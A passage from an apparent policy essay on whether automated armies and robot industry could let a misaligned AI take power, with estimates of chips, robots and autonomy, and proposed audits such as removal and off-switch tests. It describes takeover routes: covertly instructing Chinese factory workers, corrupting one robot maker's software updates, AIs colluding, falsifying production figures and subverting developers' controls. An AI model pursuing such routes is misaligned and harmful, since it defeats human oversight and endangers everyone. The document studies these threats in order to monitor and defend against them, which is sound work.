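where Y₀ is the economy's size at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. Take k = 0.1 and two economies of size 2 and 1. After four years the larger has grown to 10 and the smaller only to about 1.7, so the ratio has gone from two to six. What counts in this model is the size of the whole trading bloc, and the United States and its allies produce more than half of world GDP. They could outgrow China if they traded among themselves and kept their technology from spreading, though Davidson is very unsure how hard that would be and thinks it might be extremely hard. GDP probably flatters them, though, because it includes so many services.

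### The missing chips

China's greatest weakness in such a race is probably computing. Davidson uses semiconductors as his main example of why no country is self-sufficient. The essential steps in making them are spread across many countries, and if one country tried to do everything itself, its output would fall massively at first. China can't buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and American export controls limit its purchases of the best AI chips.

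This hardly affects drones. A guidance module for an FPV drone needs a small computer that costs a few dozen dollars. It affects the AI that would have to run the factories much more. China has about 122 million factory workers, judging by the IFR's figures. In Binder's central case, a server with eight AI chips does the thinking for at least a hundred workers, so replacing all of them would take up to

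122 million ÷ 100 × 8 ≈ 10 million chips.

Binder's estimate of how much computing AI workers need is very uncertain. If it is about right, a shortage of chips might delay China in automating its industry by a few years but wouldn't prevent it. If AI workers need a hundred times as much computing as he estimates, China couldn't automate its industry without foreign chips or a far better chip industry of its own.

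An AI might accept economic losses that a government would avoid. Davidson imagines a case in which cutting off trade temporarily reduces everyone's output to a third of its previous level, and notes that a country whose economy doubles every year would soon recover. An AI that had already taken power wouldn't risk being voted out for this, as a government might, but it would still need enough working chips to last until output recovered.

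### Factories without people

News reports sometimes describe Chinese "dark factories", which can run with the lights off because nobody works on the production floor. Such plants exist, but they are a poor guide to Chinese industry. IFR counts 166 industrial robots for every 10,000 factory workers in China, against 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea. That works out at

10,000 ÷ 166 ≈ 60 workers per robot in China,

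and about 8 in South Korea, the most automated country on the list. The United States is also ahead of China on this measure. China has the most robots because it has so much industry, and most of that industry still depends on people.

IFR's *China Tops World Record of 2 Million Factory Robots* (2025) reports that China had 2,027,000 factory robots at work in 2024, twice as many as three years earlier. The federation expects yearly installations to grow by 5 to 10% a year until 2029. Even if they grew by 10% a year and no robots wore out, China would have about 4.2 million robots by the end of 2029, or one for every 29 workers if the number of workers stayed the same.

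These ratios leave out conveyor belts, computer-controlled machine tools and other labor-saving equipment that doesn't count as a robot. They also leave out the people outside the dark factory who repair its machines, write its software and drive its deliveries. An AI would have to replace those people too, because even a plant with no workers on its production floor could stop within days without them.

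Better software could make the existing robots far more useful. Binder points out that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program each movement in advance at great cost. An AGI could in principle take control of 2 million Chinese arms and give them new tasks every hour. But most are bolted to the floor, so they would do little to repair a broken power line or clear a blocked mine. China would still need mobile machines for that work, and it has made only tens of thousands of humanoids, few of which are ready to do it.

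### Whose factories an AI would need

If a misaligned AI could win with people still working for it, its best choice of country would be China, which has the best factories and the most experienced workers. This would be true even if the AI came from an American company. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States for a similar reason. For example, American AI could instruct workers in German factories, and the first self-replicating robots would then be in Germany. The American or Chinese government might forbid American AI from instructing workers in Chinese factories, but a misaligned AI could try to do it secretly.

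In Carl Shulman's scenario, an AI offers advanced technology to states that have fallen behind, in return for sites and workers. If China were clearly losing the race to AGI, it would have a strong reason to accept and could do more with the offer than any other state. The offer might not tempt China much now. According to Vision of Humanity, Stanford University's AI Index found that the performance gap between the best Chinese and American models had essentially closed. An AI developed in China wouldn't need to bargain with a foreign government.

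An AI that wanted to do without people entirely would probably need chips and chipmaking machines from Taiwan, the Netherlands and elsewhere, as well as China's magnets, batteries and assembly plants. It could take over one country's industry and slowly rebuild what was missing, or gain influence over several countries at once, as the two AIs in *AI 2027* do when they make a deal. The second option would be much faster if the AIs could trust each other.

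This limits what Western armies could achieve by refusing to automate. Restraint would help most against a coup, because an AI could hardly seize Washington with captured American military robots if there were none. Human crews could also still bomb data centers or power stations after a takeover elsewhere. But restraint would do nothing about Chinese weapons or civilian robots anywhere. Chinese companies exported 11.32 billion yuan ($1.7 billion) of robots to 148 countries in the first quarter of 2026, according to a notice from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). A misaligned AI that corrupted one large maker's software updates could reach robots in countries whose armies had none.

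Human soldiers would not hold out for long against an automated economy that doubled every year. They would have their best chance in the first few years, while power stations and machine tools were still scarce. Binder warns that if the United States gave up the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. An AI that had taken over China would also have that industrial base.

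Matching China's automation would also be dangerous because it would give a misaligned AI a second automated army to hack. MacAskill points out that a successful hacker would control the army, rather than just disable it.

Limiting factories in both China and the United States would therefore do more than limiting one side's weapons. It would also be easier to check than a rule about software, because inspectors can count robot factories and satellite images show the power stations a growing industry needs. But China would have to give up the advantage it is best placed to win, and the United States would have to offer something of similar value, perhaps access to chips.

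## Measurements that would show a threshold being approached

Inspectors can count robot factories, but the number of factories or drones could rise for years without bringing an AI any closer to power. The three views differ on what to measure. On Bostrom and Yudkowsky's view, nothing inside the armed forces is worth counting, because a superintelligence that could invent its own weapons would be dangerous even if every army still consisted of people. The other two views suggest things to count, but governments keep some of the numbers secret and nobody collects most of the rest.

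### Control of part of an army

The most direct measure is the share of a force that could fight without human consent at any step. An auditor would calculate it by following each weapon from storage to target and noting everyone who could refuse. In a hypothetical force of 1,000 drones, software can steer 900 over the last stretch, 300 of those can also choose a target, and 20 of those 300 sit armed in boxes that open on a signal. The share is 2%, because crews still have to arm and launch the other 980.

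That figure is too low if crews would launch a corrupted drone without noticing. A soldier who attaches a charge is agreeing only to what he thinks the drone will do. The auditor should therefore make a second count that ignores people who couldn't spot the problem in time to stop it. All 300 drones that choose their own targets (30% of the force) might then qualify, since their crews never see the target before launch.

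The auditor would also want to know how many weapons run one supplier's software, and how many would obey one command account without a second person confirming the order. Public information covers only how the commands are organized. According to a Pentagon memo obtained by Vincent, the department will send President Trump its choice of commander for the new Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, the defense secretary can delegate powers he already has. Russia created an unmanned systems branch in autumn 2025, almost certainly to centralize command, and the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* forecasts that it will have around 190 battalions. A login that can direct 10,000 drones is more dangerous than a general who commands 190 battalions, because the general's officers can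 refuse orders.

An army could test whether its human units can still defeat its automated ones by holding an exercise in which it gives all the automated units to the opposing side and cuts the networks both sides share. The robots' share of the force is a poor substitute for this test because it can understate their share of the firepower. Retired general Mark Milley has predicted that robots and autonomous systems could make up 25 to 33% of US forces within 10 to 15 years, according to OECD's *Milley predicts AI-powered robots will form one-third of US military* (2024). Drones already account for over 95% of strikes in Ukraine, so an army that was one-third robots might have nearly all its firepower in that third.

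### An industry that runs without people

For the industrial view, a natural place to start is the human labor in each robot. If the 40,000 to 120,000 workers whom Epoch AI would assign to 10 million humanoids a year each work 2,000 hours, that is between

40,000 × 2,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 8 hours

and 24 hours per robot. The American company Agility plans 500 staff for its RoboFab plant, which Epoch AI expects could make about 6,000 humanoids a year, and that works out at 167 hours each. The lower range assumes that robot plants will become as efficient as today's battery and car plants.

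Neither estimate includes suppliers. Suppose final assembly takes 10 hours, and every stage of production buys half the value of its output from suppliers that use labor just as heavily. The total is then

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 hours.

A statistics agency could do the actual calculation with the input-output tables that Binder uses. The result would still be an average, so it could be only a few minutes even if there were one technician whom no machine could replace.

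The share of repairs that machines do has a similar weakness. A robot that changes 1,000 filters but can't replace one transformer has done 99.9% of the repairs, and the plant still stops. Weighting each repair by the output that depends on it would be better, but there is hardly any data to weight. The *Humanoid Robotics Milestone Tracker (2026)*, from the market-research site New Market Pitch, found that almost no company publishes maintenance or durability data for its humanoid, and that no robot has a published average time between failures. State of AI's *Why we were wrong about humanoids* lists maintenance and how often people have to intervene among the evidence that now matters most.

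Another measurement is the longest time a factory or mine runs unattended. The count should end whenever a person enters, logs in remotely or drives in a delivery. By this rule, the Ukrainian machine-gun robot that held a position for 45 days ran unattended for only two days at a time, between services. An industry can run unattended only until an essential part of it stops and the stocks that cover for that part run out. If a mine can run for 90 days but its power station needs a technician every three days, the mine stops after three days unless it has its own power.

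The doubling time of general-purpose robots should be based on the number in use, not the number produced. The research firm Interact Analysis reports in *Humanoid robot production surges tenfold in 2025 but commercial deployments remain limited* that production rose from fewer than 2,000 robots to more than 20,000, while real-world use rose by just 10%. Production doubled about every 3.6 months, but at 10% a year, use would take more than seven years to double.

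In their debate, Cotra and Lee disagree about how much humanoid robots matter here. If robotics advances quickly but companies make few humanoids, Lee will conclude that people still have an essential role. Cotra would count any kind of automation in the AI supply chain, and suggests starting with how automated the chipmaker TSMC and electricity production are today. She also proposes tracking the number of people an AI population can't do without. Both of them could use this measure, because it would fall only if machines, humanoid or not, replaced people.

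### The removal test

Cotra's definitions imply a simple test, which is to ask how far output would fall if the people left. With B again for joint output and M for the output of machines alone,

fall = 1 − M ÷ B.

A fall of less than 100% when the people are removed means adequacy, and a rise means supremacy. Testing for parity also requires a second test in which the machines are removed and the people stay. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra also counts AI research as fully automated if progress would slow by less than 25% were the leading company to fire all its technical staff, though she calls that figure "pretty arbitrary".

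In a military, the answer can change a great deal within days. The following example of front-line supply uses invented but plausible numbers. A brigade receives 10 tons a day. Forty robots carry 8 tons of it, each making one trip with 200 kilograms, and soldiers carry the other 2 tons. Enemy fire and breakdowns stop a tenth of the robots every day. The robots collect their loads from a handover point that holds 50 tons. In the example, everybody then leaves. Each row of the table adds an ability to those above it.

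| What the machines can do | Tons on day 1 | Tons on day 7 | Tons on day 30 | Fall by day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry loads while people load and steer them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Load and steer themselves | 8 | 4.3 | 0 | 100% |
| Refill the handover point and repair half of the stopped robots | 8 | 5.9 | 1.8 | 82% |
| Bring in two new robots a day | 8 | 8 | 8 | 20% |

Robots carried 80% of the supplies in every case before the people left, so this percentage doesn't predict the result. In the second row, the robots empty the handover point on the tenth day. In the last row, the fall is small enough to meet Cotra's cut-off, and the robots have also reached parity if soldiers without robots could carry only 3 tons.

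The two new robots a day have to come from a factory, however, and if people run it, the brigade still depends on them even if it can operate without its own soldiers. The test therefore has to specify who leaves and for how long. The second row would be enough for an AI that needed a brigade for one night, but one that had to keep operating after humanity was gone would need the last row and a factory that runs without people.

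The daily loss rate also matters a lot. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026), a Ukrainian commander says that robots near Kupiansk used to last 12 to 15 missions and now last three or four. If each robot lasted 3.5 missions, the robots in the second row would deliver about 1 ton on day 7 instead of 4.3 tons. Losses across the whole front can't be that high, because in October Ukraine's robots carried out about ten missions for every new robot that the army orders in a month.

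Real brigades are still in the first row. A commander told EconoTimes that robots handled about 80% of his corps' front-line logistics, but people load and steer those robots. The Lowy Institute notes that crews also need backup radios, airborne relays and workarounds for jamming. If the crews all left, deliveries would fall by nearly 100%.

An army could run a mild version of the test in training by sending a unit's crews away for a day, then for a week, and weighing the supplies that still arrive. Sending away one group at a time would overstate how well the unit runs without people, because mechanics would load the robots if only the loaders were missing.

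### What people already count

Epoch AI's production estimates are the best public data on how fast the number of robots is growing. But Epoch AI groups robots by body type, so a humanoid used for trade-fair demonstrations counts as much as one that can repair a pump.

Epoch AI also released a series of questions with the forecasting site Metaculus. These were the forecasts on 5 December 2026.

| Question | Forecast | Forecasters |
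|---|---|---|
| Will Russian or Ukrainian forces deploy a million ground robots in one year before 2031? | 25.1% | 53 |
| Will any armed force deploy at least 5,000 quadrupeds in a conflict zone before 2031? | 50% | 85 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 80% | 31 |
| When will general-purpose robots be able to build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
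| What share of high-precision reducers will Chinese makers ship by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |
| How many drone deliveries will there be in the busiest year before 2031? | 500 million | 12 |
| How many robotics companies will be worth over $100 billion before 2032? | 4.49 | 15 |

In June, forecasters on Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* expected that ability in August 2030.

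The two military forecasts on Metaculus have moved in opposite directions. *Will any national military or state-affiliated armed forces deploy at least 5,000* was at 40% in June, and *Will 1,000,000 unmanned ground vehicles be deployed by Russian or Ukrainian forces* was at 30% in August. So few people take part that a change of five or ten points may come from a few new forecasters.

The forecast for ground robots depends heavily on small differences in the growth rate. The question page gives 15,000 for Ukraine in 2025 and an expected 30,000 in 2026. If that doubling continued every year, Ukraine would deploy 480,000 in 2030. If the 2026 figure is closer to 38,000, as this year's orders suggest, and growth continued at that faster rate, Ukraine would deploy about 1.6 million in 2030. Even if Ukraine deployed a million robots, they could all have human operators.

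The house question comes closest to measuring self-sufficiency, since building a house involves many different physical tasks. None of the questions covers how long machines can work without people or who repairs them. Forecasters could easily add one, such as "What is the longest time a chip plant will have run by 2030 with nobody entering it?"

Official counts of autonomous weapons exist in the United States, but the public can't rely on seeing them. The Pentagon's yearly reports to Congress must give the date senior officials approved each weapon under Directive 3000.09, according to DefenseScoop (2024). The reports may be unclassified but can have a classified annex, according to *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066* in the legal database AGORA. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed autonomous weapons.

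A newer law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of each waiver of the directive's senior-level review, giving the reason, the weapon covered and the waiver's expected duration (AGORA also carries this text). A series of waivers would be an early sign that commanders were in a hurry. But a list of approved models doesn't show how many of each the military owns, and it may leave out defensive weapons that are exempt from the review.

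There is no good independent count either. Even if outsiders could inspect a drone's software, they might not agree on how to classify it, since people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, according to Just Security.

### Who could publish the rest

Defense ministries know, or could find out, how many weapons each supplier's software controls, how many a single account can direct, and how often officers reject a target that software proposes. They have good reason to keep the details secret, because a list of the most widely used software would show attackers what to target. They could instead publish limits, such as that no supplier's code runs on more than a fifth of the armed drones, and let a legislature's auditors check them. Intelligence agencies can publish estimates of a rival's forces, as Estonia's did for Russia's planned battalions.

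Most of the industrial figures are missing because nobody collects them, not because they are secret. Robot makers know how often their machines fail but have little reason to tell customers. Buyers and insurers could demand the failure rates, and the International Federation of Robotics could collect them along with its counts of installations. Statistics agencies could ask factories how long their most recent run without anyone on site lasted. Researchers could begin Cotra's map of the AI supply chain with public data, although thousands of small suppliers would be hard to cover.

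### Ways to misread the numbers

The most common mistake is to count uncrewed machines as autonomous. Ukraine's first robot-only attack, in December 2024, used no soldiers on the ground, but people controlled the machines remotely, according to the Modern War Institute.

Capacity figures can be even further from actual output. RoboFab has a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year but makes perhaps 150 to 500, or 1.5 to 5% of that. The figure of 190 Russian battalions is also a planned number. Even accurate production figures can overstate progress toward a self-sustaining industry if most of the robots go to laboratories, as most humanoids did in 2025.

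Demonstrations attract far more attention than routine work. In Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026), President Zelensky singles out the 2025 surrender of Russian soldiers to drones and ground robots. That was one operation, while he says Ukraine's forces had run more than 22,000 robot missions in three months. For routine work, *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (Farr, 2026) recommends judging robots by the hours of danger they spare people. Reducing danger is a sensible goal for an army, but this measure can improve greatly while the number of people needed stays the same, because an operator who moves from a truck to a basement is safer but still needed.

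Mistakes in the other direction are harder to notice. The designer of a set of tasks for humanoid robots expected that some of them, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter, would require force sensing. By his account in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, robots beat the test within months using cameras and simple grippers. Anyone who had taken the lack of touch sensors as proof that such work was years away would have been wrong. Likewise, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* was published in June 2025, and AI targeting spread through Ukraine's short-range drones later that year.

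### If growth is too fast for a warning

All of these measurements may be useless if physical growth becomes very fast after AGI. If governments decide to act once the number of robots reaches a tenth of the dangerous level, they have 3.3 doublings to respond. That is over three years if the number doubles every year, but less than seven months if it doubles every two months, and a yearly report might then appear after robots had passed that level. A misaligned AI that ran the factories could also falsify the figures.

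Auditors can check how vulnerable automated armies are to capture while those armies are still small. People decide in advance who can give orders to weapons, which AI systems can change the weapons' software, and whether a person can switch them off without going through a computer, and none of this depends on how fast robots multiply. The new US command isn't due to begin operating until October 2027, so Congress has time to ask how many machines one account will be able to direct. The audit should include physical tests, such as cutting the network and trying the off switch, because an AI that had subverted the software could fake the records.

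Auditing command accounts is less useful for an army that an AI builds for itself, because those accounts don't exist yet. The best substitute is to track which AI systems can place factory orders, reprogram robots or change production without a person's approval. This access can change in an afternoon if a company under pressure grants new permissions. If the AI has already subverted its developers' controls, as in Carl Shulman's scenario, the recorded permissions may no longer match what it can actually do.

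### Present readings

| Function | Best indicator | Present reading |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Share that can fight with no human consent at any step | Near zero in Ukraine; unpublished elsewhere |
| Command | Most weapons that one account can direct | Secret; central US headquarters due October 2027 |
| Logistics | Fall in front-line deliveries if people left | Nearly 100%, even where robots carry most supplies |
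| Holding ground | Longest time robots hold a position with no human help | About two days |
| Manufacturing | Human hours per robot, including suppliers | Unknown; roughly 8 to 170 for the robot factory alone |
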